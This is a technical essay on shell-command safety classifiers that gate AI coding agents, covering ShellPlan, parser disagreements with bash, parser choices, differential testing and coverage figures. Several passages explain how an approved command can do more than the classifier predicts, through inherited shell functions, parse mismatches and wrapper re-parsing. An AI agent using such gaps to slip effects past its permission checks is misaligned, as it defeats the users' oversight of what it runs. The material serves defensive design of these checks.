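The agent proposes `wc -l notes.txt`, and the classifier predicts that the command will read `notes.txt` and print a number. After approval, the tool passes the command to a new bash process, which inherits the function. Bash calls the function, which writes the date to `stamp.txt` and then runs the real `wc`. The printed number is correct, so the agent probably won't notice the write to `stamp.txt`.

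The write to `stamp.txt` is in *E(c, s)* but not in *P(c)*, so the analysis is unsound for this command. The proof fails at its first step, which assumes that `wc` runs the expected program. The later steps are valid but depend on that assumption, so `cat notes.txt | wc -l` and every other command containing `wc` also lose their guarantee. The parse tree was correct, so a better parser wouldn't help.

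Starting bash with `-p` would have kept the function out. If the tool runs `bash -lc` instead, bash first reads the user's profile, which makes any functions defined there available too. In each case, the classifier's guarantee depends on what another program has set up.

### ShellPlan

An alternative is to stop giving approved text to bash. *ParseGap* (Li, preprint, November 2026) presents ShellPlan, a system that parses a command once, checks the result, and runs that same result itself. It starts programs through `execve`, the system call that runs a program file with a given list of arguments, so no shell reads the text a second time.

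ShellPlan turns the text into a plan with the following grammar, in which a vertical bar without quotation marks again separates alternatives:

```
plan    = command
        | plan ";" plan
        | plan "&&" plan
        | plan "||" plan
        | plan "|" plan
command = assignments, literal program name, words, redirections
word    = literal text, variables, patterns and $(plan)
```

In ShellPlan, the program name must be literal. The other words may contain variables, file-name patterns and nested plans. Every nested plan is strictly smaller than the plan around it. Plans cannot contain loops, conditionals or function definitions. Li also lists `~`, `{a,b}`, `>&2` and `$?` among the unsupported features. ShellPlan escalates any command it can't compile.

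Before running anything, ShellPlan checks every command in the plan, including those inside `$(...)`. It approves the plan only if:

- the policy permits each program, and none is an interpreter or another program that ShellPlan classes as hazardous;
- the arguments fit the program's specification, if it has one;
- any assignments in front of the program set only permitted variables, such as those for language, time zone and display;
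- the redirections stay within the permitted paths;
- nothing running in the same pipeline as `git` writes to a file or runs a program without a specification.

The specifications cover 20 utilities, including `cat`, `grep`, `find`, `sed` and read-only uses of `git`. Each lists the options and number of arguments that ShellPlan accepts, and ShellPlan escalates anything else. For example, it does not accept the `sort` option for writing to a file. An earlier prototype without these lists admitted 32 of 55 test cases in which a permitted inspection program wrote a file or started another program.

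ShellPlan then carries out the expansions itself and repeats the check on the actual arguments. This second check is necessary for commands such as `uniq`, which removes repeated adjacent lines. The specification for `uniq` allows at most one file name, because `uniq` writes its output to the second file if given two. In `uniq $names`, the first check finds a single word. If `names` holds `a.txt b.txt`, that word expands to two file names, and the second check stops the command before it starts.

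The executor also checks that the program file is outside the agent's workspace, because the agent could have replaced a file inside it. For `git`, ShellPlan also reads the configuration of every repository it can find in the workspace and stops if any setting isn't on its list of harmless ones.

ShellPlan treats redirections similarly. Under a read-only policy, output may go only to `/dev/null`, which discards everything. If the policy permits writes in the workspace, ShellPlan opens each directory on the path in turn without following symbolic links. It opens the final file without emptying it, confirms that it is an ordinary file with only one name, and only then empties it. This closes most of the gap between checking a path and using it. In a test of 1,000 rounds, another process kept swapping a directory for a link to a location outside the workspace while ShellPlan tried to write there.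 No write went outside the workspace, but in 741 rounds ShellPlan stopped with an error that its code didn't handle.

### What ShellPlan's theorems establish

Li proves two theorems about a mathematical model of ShellPlan. The first covers what ShellPlan can run with and without approval. If it doesn't approve a plan, it runs none of the plan's commands and opens none of the files in the plan's redirections. At most it runs a few fixed probes, such as a query for Git's settings. If it approves the plan, every process it starts directly is either one of those probes or a command from the plan that has passed the repeat check. It passes no part of the original text to a shell.

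The proof is by induction on the height of the plan. ShellPlan starts a plan's programs in only one place, immediately after the checks. A nested plan has a smaller height than the plan containing it, so the induction hypothesis covers it.

This theorem doesn't need an assumption that ShellPlan and bash read the text in the same way. If they differ, the user may get a wrong result, but ShellPlan still runs only what it approved. Li found a case of this:

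```
echo "hello world" | echo test=$(cat)
```

Bash prints `test=hello world` because `cat` reads from the pipe. ShellPlan connects `cat` to `/dev/null` and prints `test=`. Both programs stay within the policy, so the mistake affects correctness but not safety. The inherited `wc` function can't interfere, because only a shell looks up shell functions.

The second theorem limits what the programs can do after they start. It applies when every program in the plan has a specification, and it rests on two assumptions:

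- **A trusted base.** Inherited environment variables, configuration outside the workspace and program files outside the workspace are trustworthy. An attacker controls only files in the workspace and text that the agent reads.
- **Specified behaviour.** A utility that runs with accepted arguments writes no files apart from its normal output, interprets its options as the specification does, and starts other programs only under trusted configuration. The exceptions are the temporary files of `sort` and the index file that some `git` commands refresh.

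Under these assumptions, every process is a command from the plan, a probe, or a helper specified in trusted configuration. Apart from whatever those helpers write, the only files written are permitted redirection targets, temporary files of `sort`, and Git's index. The theorem doesn't limit what the plan may read, and Li treats an approved command reading files outside the workspace as out of scope. A policy that protects private files would need further rules.

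Li tested parts of the second assumption. The specifications matched the real programs on whether an option takes the next word as its value for all 1,213 options of the specified utilities. An earlier round had found nine mismatches. Li also tried 85 permitted Git settings with nine Git commands each and found no unexpected programs among the 765 runs. These tests are good evidence about option parsing and Git settings on the versions Li used, but they don't show directly that every combination of accepted arguments writes no file.

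The model and the program can also differ. Li's first two rounds of auditing found 14 security faults in earlier versions of ShellPlan. The third round included 21 new probes that would have broken the policy under bash, and none succeeded. However, Li found an unusual directory layout that the check for Git folders did not recognise. The proposition about redirections is still true as worded, since it only excludes folders that the check recognises. The preprint contains proof sketches and leaves the full proofs to a companion appendix.

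A test on commands from real agents shows where the second theorem no longer applies. ShellPlan approved 348 commands under its read-only policy. Five of them refreshed Git's index, which the assumption allows, and none had any other forbidden effect. When Li extended the policy to allow `pytest`, which runs a project's tests, 44 of 398 approved commands had effects that the policy forbids. All 44 ran `pytest`, which has no specification and can run any code in the project.

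### Ten everyday commands

The table applies the grammar to ten commands. Most use programs that coding agents run often, according to the University of Washington's *Breaking Down Bash Commands in TraceLab* (2026), which reports that Claude tends to prefer `grep`, `head` and `tail`, Codex uses `sed` more, and both run Git and Python. The verdicts assume a fresh bash process with no aliases or inherited functions, a known current directory, and a classifier that tracks `cd` and has descriptions of the standard utilities.

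| Command | Plain words only? | Inside the fragment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `grep -rn 'def' src \| head -n 20` | Yes | Inside | Both programs only read with these arguments. |
| `cd src && grep -rn 'def' .` | Yes | Inside | The classifier knows the new directory. ShellPlan doesn't track `cd`, so it escalates. |
| `sed -n '1,40p' app.py` | Yes | Inside | The classifier must read the `sed` script, because other scripts can write files. |
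| `rm old.txt` | Yes | Inside | The prediction is exact: `rm` may delete one named file. |
| `git status` | Yes | Inside, after a check of the repository's settings | Those settings can make Git start other programs. |
| `tail -n 5 build.log > last.txt` | No | Inside | The path is literal, provided that it isn't a link. |
| `for f in a.txt b.txt; do wc -l "$f"; done` | No | Inside | The list is literal. ShellPlan's grammar has no loops. |
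| `python3 report.py` | Yes | Outside | The effects depend on a program in another language. |
| `source venv/bin/activate` | Yes | Outside | Bash runs the contents of a file in the current shell. |
| `"$EDITOR" notes.txt` | No | Outside | A variable supplies the command word. |

A command can be inside the fragment and still be unacceptable. The classifier can easily establish that `rm old.txt` deletes a file, so a read-only policy rejects it. `python3 report.py` may only print a total, but the classifier can't establish this from the shell command.

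Even when a command contains only plain words, a classifier may not be able to predict what it will do. Codex's syntax rules can split `python3 report.py` into its exact two words, but a user's rule that allows `python3` by name then approves the command whatever `report.py` contains. The classifier could read the file and try to analyse the Python code, but it would need a Python grammar, assumptions about imported libraries, and some way to ensure that the file doesn't change before Python opens it.

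## Does the classifier's parser read a command the way bash does?

The soundness proof assumes that bash builds the same parse tree as the classifier, but in most agents nothing guarantees this. The classifier parses the proposed text, checks the tree and returns allow. The agent's tool then gives the original text to bash, which parses it again from the beginning. All eight coding agents that Li examined work this way. Li writes the verdict on a text *s* as

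> verdict(*s*) = rules(parse(*s*))

where "parse" is the classifier's parser and "rules" is its policy. If the verdict is allow, the shell receives *s*, not parse(*s*).

A parser disagreement is a case in which the classifier's parser and bash give the same text different parse trees. The predicted effects *P(c)* then come from one tree and the actual effects *E(c, s)* from another, so the prediction can be wrong even if the classifier did everything else correctly. Here is a harmless case:

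```
[[ apple < banana ]]
```

In bash, `[[ apple < banana ]]` tests whether `apple` sorts before `banana` and opens no file. POSIX shell has no `[[` test, so a parser built only for POSIX treats the same text as a simple command called `[[` that takes its input from a file called `banana`. A classifier using that parser would predict a file read that never happens.

At worst, that mistake results in an unnecessary question to the user. Li counts a disagreement between the two parsers as a parsing failure only if it concerns where a command begins or ends, or what its words are, and leads the classifier to allow something the policy forbids. Parse trees can also differ harmlessly, for instance in how they group `a && b && c`.

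### Patterns and tokenisers

The simplest classifiers search the command's text for patterns, such as the word `rm` or the name of a protected folder, without building a syntax tree. A search is quick and doesn't depend on the version of bash, but it only reports whether a pattern matched, so it has no way to flag text it can't handle.

Patterns are also a poor match for the shell's rules. Régis-Gianas and colleagues concluded that regular expressions, the usual notation for text patterns, can't even specify how the shell recognises tokens, because that depends on the parser's position in the grammar. Their project's slides illustrate this with the newline character:

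```
for i in 0 1
# Some interesting numbers
do echo $i \
+ $i
done
```

The newlines that end the first and fourth lines are tokens in the grammar. The newline after the comment has no effect, the one after the backslash joins two lines, and the last one ends the whole command. A program has to follow the structure of the loop to tell them apart.

A tokeniser goes one step further and divides the text into words. Python's standard library includes one called `shlex`, which splits text at spaces and understands quotation marks. The documentation of bashlex, a bash parser written in Python, compares the two on this line:

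```
cat <(echo "a $(echo b)") | tee
```

- `shlex` returns five items: `cat`, `<(echo`, `a $(echo b))`, `|` and `tee`.
- bashlex returns four: `cat`, `<(echo "a $(echo b)")`, `|` and `tee`.

Bash treats everything from `<(` to its closing parenthesis as one word that contains commands. `shlex` doesn't recognize process substitution, so it breaks the word at the first space inside it. It also returns the pipe as an ordinary item, so the classifier has to work out that `tee` starts a new command. `shlex` reports an error for an unclosed quotation mark but accepts a lone `fi`, because it doesn't check shell grammar.

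### A parser built for editors

Several coding agents use Tree-sitter, a parsing library that comes from text editors. According to its *Introduction*, Tree-sitter aims to be fast enough to parse a file on every keystroke and robust enough to give useful results when the file contains syntax errors. Both goals suit an editor, because code is invalid most of the time while someone is typing it, and the editor should still colour the rest of the file correctly.

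A classifier needs to reject invalid text instead of repairing it, because a plausible tree for such text may have little to do with what bash will run. Tree-sitter records the error, but the caller has to check for it. *Crate tree_sitter_bash*, the Rust documentation for Tree-sitter's bash grammar, gives an example that parses `echo "hello world!"` and then separately calls `has_error()` to confirm that the tree contains no errors. Codex includes this check, and a classifier that leaves it out will accept repaired trees.

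If the grammar accepts a text but divides it differently from bash, checking the tree for errors won't reveal the difference. The parsing call also doesn't take the bash version or options such as `extglob` as input, so it returns the same tree regardless of how the shell that runs the command is configured.

### Ports and reimplementations

bashlex is closer to bash. Its developer translated most of it line by line from the C code of bash's own parser, as a basis for explainshell, a website that explains commands. It runs nothing, and its tree includes the commands inside substitutions. It has no support for arithmetic such as `$((2+3))`, and it treats the more complicated forms of `${...}` as literal text, with no structure inside. A classifier has to regard those forms as unknown.

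A translated parser also becomes outdated as bash changes, and bashlex follows one revision of the bash source. The piwheels page *bashlex* dates the first release to September 2014 and the latest listed release to January 2023. Ramey's new treatment of `$(...)` arrived in bash 5.2, eight years after that first release, and `${ date; }` followed in 5.3. Because bashlex was translated from older code, it probably handles neither as current bash does.

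Rable, a newer parser written in Rust, avoids two of these problems. It names bash 5.3 as its target, and its parsing function requires the caller to state whether extended patterns are on. If the text isn't valid, the function returns an error with a line number instead of a tree. Rable's developer reports that it passes all 1,604 tests in its main collection, but those tests come from Parable, an earlier Python parser, and check whether Rable's output is identical to Parable's. Parable's developer checked that output against bash's internal parser, so the evidence that Rable agrees with bash is mostly indirect.

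### Why the Morbig developers distrusted shell parsers

The developers of Morbig, the parser for Debian's package scripts, considered using an existing shell's parser and decided against it. Régis-Gianas and Treinen (2018), in *Parsing [S]hell*, report that the parser of dash, a small shell that Debian uses as `/bin/sh`, was about 1,600 lines of handwritten C. Bash had a formal grammar, but it was entirely different from the one in the POSIX standard and had about 5,000 further lines of C around it. Régis-Gianas and colleagues objected that such code works character by character and is hard to relate to the standard, so anyone checking whether it implements a particular rule has to reconstruct the rule from the code.

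Morbig is designed to make that comparison easy. Its grammar is the standard's grammar with five conflicts repaired, and a program generates the parser from it. When Morbig reads a word like `for`, it checks whether the parser could continue if the word were reserved. If so, Morbig treats it as a reserved word, and otherwise as ordinary text. This check implements, in a few lines of code, the standard's rule that a word is reserved only where the grammar expects a reserved word. Morbig rejects any script that doesn't fit the grammar, and according to Debian it can record the error, go on to the next file and report how many it rejected.

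Even so, the slides' answer to whether anyone should trust Morbig yet is "Of course NO!" The developers aimed to write code that an expert could check against the standard, and they didn't claim to have achieved that.

Their reasons apply only partly to a safety classifier. The Debian project wanted its scripts to follow POSIX, so a parser too unreadable to check against the standard was a liability. A classifier needs to know how the bash program on the user's machine will interpret a command. Where bash departs from POSIX, even a perfect POSIX parser gives the wrong tree. Bash's own parser is by definition right about what bash will do, though its 5,000 lines of C may be hard to trust as an implementation of POSIX.

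### Calling the shell's own parser

Libdash and libbash reuse the parser from a real shell. Libdash contains dash's parser, and both PaSh and Smoosh use it. Greenberg and Blatt considered it good enough because dash is the default `/bin/sh` on Debian and Ubuntu, but they noted that it lacks common extensions such as `[[`, mishandles multibyte characters, and is written in C, where memory errors can become security holes. Libdash is a sensible choice if the agent's tool runs commands with dash, but not if it runs them with bash, which has a different parser.

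Libbash is the counterpart for bash. Sabar changed bash's build settings to produce a library instead of a program, and wrote a function that does only as much of bash's normal start-up as parsing needs. He worked this out by trial and error, removing lines for as long as the parser still worked. Python code then repeatedly calls the bash function that reads one command, and copies each resulting tree.

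The trees don't break words into smaller parts. Bash stores a word as a string with a few flags, such as one that marks a dollar sign. For `touch "notes-$(date +%F).txt"`, the tree has a command with two words, and `date` is only part of the text of the second. To find the inner command, the classifier has to locate the start and end of `$(...)` itself, allowing for quotation marks, and call the parser again on the text between them. This extra code can also interpret the text differently from bash.

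Sabar worked around the gap in PaSh by having a subshell run `echo` on each word to expand it. That is fine for a program that will run the script anyway. A classifier can't do this before the command is approved, because expanding `$(date)` runs `date`.

The start-up function also makes the parser depend on its environment, because it checks two environment variables to decide whether to turn on POSIX mode. In a comment beside the check, a programmer asks whether the function should consider the user's environment at all. For a classifier it should, provided that the environment is the one in which the command will run. If the classifier runs as a separate service with different variables, the same C code can build a different tree for the same command.

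Here is how the approaches compare:

| Parser | Made for | Text it can't parse | Shell version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | Searching | Gives no signal | None |
| `shlex` | Splitting simple command lines | Reports unclosed quotation marks only | None |
| tree-sitter-bash | Text editors | Returns a tree, with errors marked | The grammar's own |
| bashlex | Explaining commands | Reports an error | One older revision of bash |
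| Rable | General use | Reports an error | Bash 5.3 |
| Morbig | Verifying Debian scripts | Rejects the script | The POSIX standard |
| Libdash | Analysing POSIX scripts | Reports an error | The dash it comes from |
| Libbash | Running bash scripts in parallel | Reports an error | The bash it comes from |

A reported error helps only if the classifier acts on it. *CARE* (2026) presents a command checker for AI agents. The checker denies a command by default if it fails to parse and also contains a word from a high-risk list. The second condition is too lenient for a sound analysis. Without a parse tree, the classifier cannot make a prediction, so it has no basis for approving any command that fails to parse, whatever words the command contains.

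*CARE* also compares parsers for several shell dialects and reports that they group the arguments differently in some commands of the form `bash -lc "npm install ..."`. Such a difference is a good reason to escalate the command. Matching parses are weaker evidence that the command was read correctly, because two parsers can share the same mistake, especially if one is modelled on the other.

### Testing a classifier against bash

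Differential testing looks for disagreements by experiment. *ShellFuzzer* (Felici, Pozzi and Furia, 2024) explains that the method comes from compiler testing, where testers give the same program to several compilers and report any difference in how the results behave. The direct equivalent for bash parsers is to compare the syntax trees they produce. Rable's developer does this with a tool that alters existing test scripts at random, 10,000 times by default, and compares Rable's trees with Parable's. Further tests compare Rable's trees with output from bash's own parser.

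For a complete classifier, Li compares the verdict with what the command really does:

1. Prepare a container, an isolated environment, with no network connection and a fresh copy of a test project.
2. Give the text to the unmodified classifier and record its verdict.
3. Run the same text with bash in the container, whatever the verdict was, and record which programs start and which files change.
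4. Compare the recorded effects with the policy. If the classifier returned allow and any effect is forbidden, the classifier has failed the test.

Li calls a text active if it has at least one forbidden effect, and only active texts count towards the failure rate. Otherwise a tester could make any classifier look safe by adding thousands of alarming strings that bash rejects as syntax errors.

This design avoids the problem Felici and colleagues faced of knowing what a shell should do with a randomly generated script. They used one generator that produces only valid scripts, which the shell should accept, and two that produce only invalid ones, for which it should report an error. A classifier test runs the command in bash and treats what bash does as the right answer, even where that behaviour is a bug. The policy then determines whether the result is acceptable.

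Li found that 7 of the 15 enforcement defects catalogued across eight coding agents in November 2026 were parsing defects. These figures count distinct causes, not how often each one occurs.

A failed test proves that the classifier's analysis is unsound for that command, but a passed test doesn't prove it sound, because soundness covers every permitted starting state and the test tries only one. In a container without a file called `notes.txt`, the earlier command `test -f notes.txt && touch found.txt` changes nothing, so a classifier that overlooked the `touch` would pass. Comparing trees would catch this, because the `touch` would be missing from the classifier's tree whether or not it ran. Li's monitors, which do the recording in step 3, detect new processes and lasting changes to files, so the test would also miss a command that only read a private file.

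Tests can find disagreements between the parser and bash that nobody thought to look for, but they can't rule out all disagreements because there are infinitely many possible commands. To do that, a developer has to change how the classifier and the shell are connected.

### Two remedies and what they cost

One remedy is for the classifier to use bash's own parser, which libbash makes available, so that it shares even the parser's bugs. In Sabar's tests, for example, one script failed because bash's parser dropped a parenthesis from a `case` statement inside `$(...)`. Sabar reported this as a bug, which it was for PaSh, but a classifier's parser should keep the bug for as long as the bash that runs the commands has it.

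This ties the classifier to one build of bash. When the user's system updates bash, the classifier needs a matching library, and an agent that works on several machines may need several. The classifier also has to copy in the aliases and options that will be in force when bash reads the command, and run a lot of C code on text that an attacker may have influenced. Felici and colleagues found eight previously unknown faults in mksh, another shell. The mksh maintainers confirmed seven, including two memory errors that also affected bash. It is therefore safer to run the parser in a separate process with no access to files or the network, where a fault can't do much harm.

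The other remedy is to run the approved tree directly, as ShellPlan does, so that bash never parses the text. The developer then has to reimplement the shell's expansions, pipes and redirections, and will support only part of the language. When Li gave ten models the same harmless tasks, they completed 74 out of 100 under ShellPlan and 93 with no check. Most of the drop came from smaller models.

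PaSh parses a script into a tree, changes the tree, prints it as a new script and runs that. A classifier could similarly give bash a script printed from the approved tree instead of the agent's original text. Bash would still parse the script, but in the printer's uniform style, so unusual spacing or line breaks in the original could no longer make bash and the classifier disagree. This requires a correct printer. Sabar found several faults in bash's own printing function, one of which adds a name to a background command where the grammar doesn't allow one. A printer built for PaSh did better, handling 472 of 473 test scripts. But if the printer copies words unchanged, bash and the classifier can still disagree about what is inside them.

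### When a wrapper adds another parser

The classifier and bash may not be the only two programs that parse a command. An agent's tool may run commands on another computer through `ssh`, inside a container through `docker exec`, or as a step in an automated build. Any of these can place the command inside a longer one, which a further shell parses first. Take this command:

```
echo '$(date)'
```

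The single quotes make `$(date)` plain text, so the command prints those seven characters and starts no other program. Now suppose that a tool pastes it between double quotes to build a new command:

```
bash -c "echo '$(date)'"
```

Inside double quotes, single quotes are ordinary characters. The outer shell therefore runs `date` and puts the result into the text before the inner bash starts, so the output is today's date. A classifier that approved the original `echo` used the right parser and analysed it correctly, but still missed that `date` would run.

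In *QuoteBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often one extra parser of this kind spoils a command. They gave models 56 small tasks, such as writing an exact piece of text to a file, and checked the final state of the files. They then reran each stored answer with one added layer of double quotes, but without the extra backslashes that would protect special characters. In eight model configurations, the success rate fell by 55.4 to 73.2 percentage points. Repeating the test through a real `ssh` connection gave the same losses in seven of them and differed by one task in the eighth.

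The tasks deliberately include awkward quotation marks and symbols, so these figures are weak evidence of how often everyday commands break. But extra parsers do cause trouble in practice, and five of the 17 public incident reports that the study retained involved one. The commands that failed solely because of the added layer were well formed until the wrapper changed them, so checking the command by itself is also not much help. ShellCheck, a widely used program that finds mistakes in shell scripts, flagged only 34.6 per cent of them.

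Li and colleagues measured task success, not safety, but the same change that corrupts a file's contents can invalidate a classifier's prediction. Correct escaping eliminated the loss, as did writing the command to a temporary script and running the script. Both fixes require control over the point where the wrapper inserts the text, and the program that proposes or checks the command may not have that control.

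The classifier should therefore check the exact text that the first shell will receive, after every wrapper has been applied. It can then treat the text for each inner shell like the argument of `eval`. If a tool starts bash directly and passes the command as a separate item in the argument list, no outer shell parses it first. With `ssh`, the last shell to parse the command runs on another machine and may not be bash, so the classifier also needs to know which shell it is, its version and its settings.

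## How much of what people and agents run falls inside that part?

The share of commands that a classifier can approve depends on who wrote the commands and which ones the researcher counts. The most detailed measurements come from a recent preprint by Li, its only author, who also built ShellPlan, the system that executes its own approved plan without bash. Li ran ShellPlan on commands from recorded agent runs and from a collection of human-written commands. Li plans to release the program and data later, so nobody else can check the figures yet. However, Li fixed the test protocol in advance, froze the program before running these tests, and reported a prediction that failed.

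### ShellPlan on recorded commands

Li used 60 recorded runs on 24 software projects. In 48 of the runs, agents worked on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. In the other 12, OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, worked on a similar benchmark. Li replayed the commands in containers, traced their effects, and identified 564 steps as read-only. The human-written commands came from NL2Bash, a 2018 collection that pairs English requests with bash commands.

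| Source | What Li counted | Approved under a read-only policy |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified runs | 456 read-only steps | 343 (75.2%) |
| OpenHands runs | 108 read-only steps | 0 |
| NL2Bash | 1,523 distinct commands of any kind | 434 (28.5%) |

The figure for OpenHands is zero because ShellPlan doesn't support `cd`. All 345 commands in those runs, read-only or not, began by changing to the project's folder with `cd` and continued after `&&`, so ShellPlan escalated every one.

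The NL2Bash figure isn't comparable with the other two because its denominator includes commands that write or delete files, which a read-only policy is supposed to stop, and counts each distinct command once, however common it is. It is best treated as a minimum for the share of the collection that a classifier can analyse. Of the 434 approved commands, 407 gave exactly the same output and exit status as bash, and one gave a wrong result, the mismatch between `echo` and `cat` described earlier. The other 26 included commands with varying output, very long listings and clean refusals partway through.

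The 75.2 per cent leaves out most of what the agents did. The 60 runs contain 1,457 bash commands, and ShellPlan approved 348 of them, or 24 per cent. Five of the 348 refreshed Git's index, so they don't count among the 343 read-only steps. Many of the other commands presumably edited files or ran tests, which an agent must do to fix a bug but a read-only policy should not approve.

### Refusals that come from bash and refusals that don't

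A classifier may refuse a command because part of it depends on values bash fills in at run time, as with `$viewer notes.txt`, where the program depends on the value of `viewer`. It may also refuse because its developer hasn't added support for a predictable feature, or because the policy doesn't list the program. Better engineering can remove the last two kinds of refusal, but avoiding the first requires more information about the shell state.

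ShellPlan escalated 221 read-only steps, 130 of them because it did not support `cd` and 68 because it had no entry for `nl`. Nothing in the bash language made these 198 escalations, 89.6 per cent of the total, necessary.

That leaves 23 refusals with other causes. The OpenHands steps presumably account for 108 of the 130 `cd` refusals, and the SWE-bench runs for the other 22. So ShellPlan approved 343 of the 366 SWE-bench steps that it didn't refuse over `cd` or `nl`. It refused at most 23 of the 366, about 6 per cent, because bash made them unpredictable, and it may have refused some of the 23 because it lacked another feature or entry.

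ShellPlan approved 343 of the 564 steps across both sets of runs, or 60.8 per cent. Tracking `cd` would raise the total to 473, or 83.9 per cent, if `cd` was the only obstacle in all 130 steps where it prevented approval. Adding an entry for `nl` as well could raise it to 541, or 95.9 per cent. On the SWE-bench runs alone, tracking `cd` would add at most 22 steps, raising coverage from 75.2 per cent to no more than 80 per cent.

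These are upper limits, because Li's counts assign each refusal to one cause. A command that starts with `cd` may also use `nl` or a loop, and ShellPlan would then refuse it for that instead. If `cd` were allowed and the 130 commands then passed as often as the SWE-bench steps that `cd` didn't stop (79 per cent), ShellPlan would approve about 446 of the 564 steps, also 79 per cent. This is a more plausible guess than 83.9 per cent, but it assumes that OpenHands issues the same kinds of command as the SWE-bench agents.

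The pooled percentage also depends on Li's choice of 48 runs of one kind and 12 of the other. With a larger share of OpenHands runs, current coverage would look worse and the gain from tracking `cd` would look larger. The 108 OpenHands steps aren't independent of each other, since they all reflect one agent's habit.

Tracking the working directory would be fairly easy for the OpenHands commands, which give the folder's full path and join the next command with `&&`, so that next command can start in only one directory.

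### Eight agents' checkers on the same commands

Li also tested the checkers of eight coding agents on a separate set of 161 read-only commands, and on 316 commands that weren't read-only. To build the read-only set, Li started with 184 candidates and removed 20 script fragments that couldn't run alone and three commands with macOS-specific options.

| Checker | Read-only commands escalated, of 161 | Other commands allowed, of 316 |
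|---|---|---|
| Five agents with few escalations | 0 to 6 | 12 to 219 |
| ShellPlan | 12 | 0 |
| One agent in between | 18 | 18 |
| The two strictest agents | 28 and 37 | 2 each |

A low escalation rate means little by itself. The agent that escalated nothing also allowed 219 of the other commands, though Li tested it with its standard check because it had no equivalent of the shared policy. The remaining four agents in the first group allowed between 12 and 53. Codex had the highest escalation rate, 23 per cent, which fits its rule of splitting only chains of plain words.

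The rates were much higher on real agent runs. ShellPlan escalated 7.5 per cent of the 161 commands and none of another 160 that Li had assembled, but 39 per cent of the 564 recorded steps. The rate for the checker in another agent, Continue, rose from 11 per cent to 68 per cent. A developer who measures coverage on a hand-picked test set should expect lower coverage on an agent's own commands.

On the recorded runs, the differences between some of the parsers also nearly disappeared. Under the same read-only policy, the checkers of Codex, Gemini CLI and Roo Code approved 342, 350 and 353 commands, against ShellPlan's 348. Codex approved almost as many commands as ShellPlan even though it accepts much less of bash's syntax, which suggests that the shared list of permitted programs limited these four checkers more than their parsers did. The other checkers that Li reports individually in this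 comparison approved between 185 and 1,198 commands, so the shared policy didn't produce the same result for every checker.

### What agents put into a shell command

Sixty runs are a small sample, but other work gives some idea of how typical they are. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 a shell as their only tool for 174 tasks in a simulated software company and 480 in banking, consulting and law. In both settings, over 94 per cent of shell calls had some kind of composition, such as a pipe, a substitution, a loop or several lines.

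The analysable fragment includes pipes, `&&` and simple loops, so this doesn't put 94 per cent of the calls outside it. At the software company, about half the calls contained a pipe and about half contained `&&` or `||`. But combining commands does make approval harder, because every command in a call has to pass. The median call at the company contained four commands. If a classifier approved 95 per cent of individual commands, and the refusals fell at random, it would approve only about 81 per cent of four-command calls.

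In the professional tasks, GPT-5.5 used a here-document marker in 82.7 per cent of its calls, and the median call contained one shell command. Most of the text was a program in another language. Mak and colleagues searched the whole text for markers, so a `for` inside a Python program counted as a loop. Most of the apparent loops disappeared when they removed embedded code and quoted text. The Bash itself was therefore much simpler than it appeared from the raw counts, but the calls' effects depended on embedded code that a shell parser doesn't analyse.

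Agents also often write a program to a file and then run it:

```
cat <<'END' > hello.py
print("hello")
END
python3 hello.py
```

A classifier that supports here-documents can predict exactly what the first command does, which is write one line to `hello.py`. It would have to analyse Python to predict what the second does.

*What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) counts the commands in 15,389 runs of the model DeepSeek-V3.2, and both steps are common in those runs. The model used `cat` 88,208 times, and 50.9 per cent of those uses wrote a file instead of reading one. It used four commands that run other code, `python3`, `python`, `node` and `bash`, a total of 38,402 times. That total excludes test runners and build tools, and is 13 per cent of the 291,984 commands that the study classed as observations or actions. Some of these uses may only have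 printed a version number, but probably most ran code whose effects aren't in the shell text.

A few programs can account for most commands. According to *FACET* (2026), `cat`, `python3` and `ls` made up 69.5 per cent of 39,136 commands in 1,270 successful runs, and the ten most common names made up 88.4 per cent. But `python3` is among them, so describing the ten most common programs doesn't bring 88.4 per cent of the commands into the fragment. The study's command parser also couldn't fully recover operations that the shell generated while running.

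Agents that only explore code run simpler commands. In *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026), an agent using Claude Sonnet averaged 14.1 commands over 10.4 steps, and one using a Mistral model averaged 6.1 commands over 5.7 steps. They mostly used `cat`, `head`, `grep`, `ls`, `find` and Git. A classifier with good descriptions of those programs should do well on such work, although `git checkout`, which was also frequent, can change files.

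The mix of bash commands also depends on the agent's other tools. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that, in three configurations of a workload, a dedicated file-reading tool accounted for 29.8 to 41.7 per cent of tool calls and bash for 23.2 to 30 per cent. If an agent reads files through a separate tool, many of the easiest commands never reach the shell classifier, so it may cover a smaller share of the commands that remain, even though the agent is doing the same work.

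None of these studies of command shape measures how many commands a sound classifier could approve. *AgentLogs* (2026), a much larger corpus, could be used to measure this. It contains 28,487,431 tool calls with their arguments, from 635,886 sessions on 40,565 popular GitHub repositories. Nearly all of them come from GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. *AgentLogs* notes that TraceLab, an earlier collection from developers' own machines, removes the tool inputs before release, so nobody could run a classifier on its commands.

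### Scripts in Debian packages

The best large sample of scripts written by people is older. Jeannerod and colleagues counted the constructs in the 31,484 Debian package scripts that their parser accepted.

| Construct | Occurrences | Scripts containing it |
|---|---|---|
| `if` | 56,643 | 27,122 |
| `case` | 6,227 | 5,296 |
| `.` (run another file) | 4,922 | 2,900 |
| `while` | 4,045 | 3,929 |
| `for` | 3,564 | 2,400 |
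| Function definition | 3,455 | 1,500 |
| `eval` | 42 | 30 |

Fewer than one script in a thousand used `eval`, while about one in eleven used `.` to run another file. For these scripts, obtaining the contents of sourced files would help a classifier far more than analysing `eval`.

The methods described earlier for loops and functions can handle much of the rest. Only one function definition was recursive, so a classifier could replace nearly all function calls with the function's body. Of the 3,564 `for` loops, 1,147 had a variable in their list, 213 had a command substitution and 126 had a file-name pattern. At least 2,078 (58 per cent) therefore had a fixed list that a classifier could write out in full. More than 80 per cent of the `case` statements tested the script's first argument, and Debian's policy lists the possible values of that argument. The `while` loops, found in about an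 eighth of the scripts, would need more work.

The sample is biased towards predictable scripts. It excludes 296 scripts written for bash instead of POSIX shell, and tools generated part of the rest. An earlier project, cited by Jeannerod and colleagues, found that 52 templates covered 64.3 per cent of the 25,440 scripts in an older Debian release. People typing at a terminal and agents improvising a fix don't work from templates.

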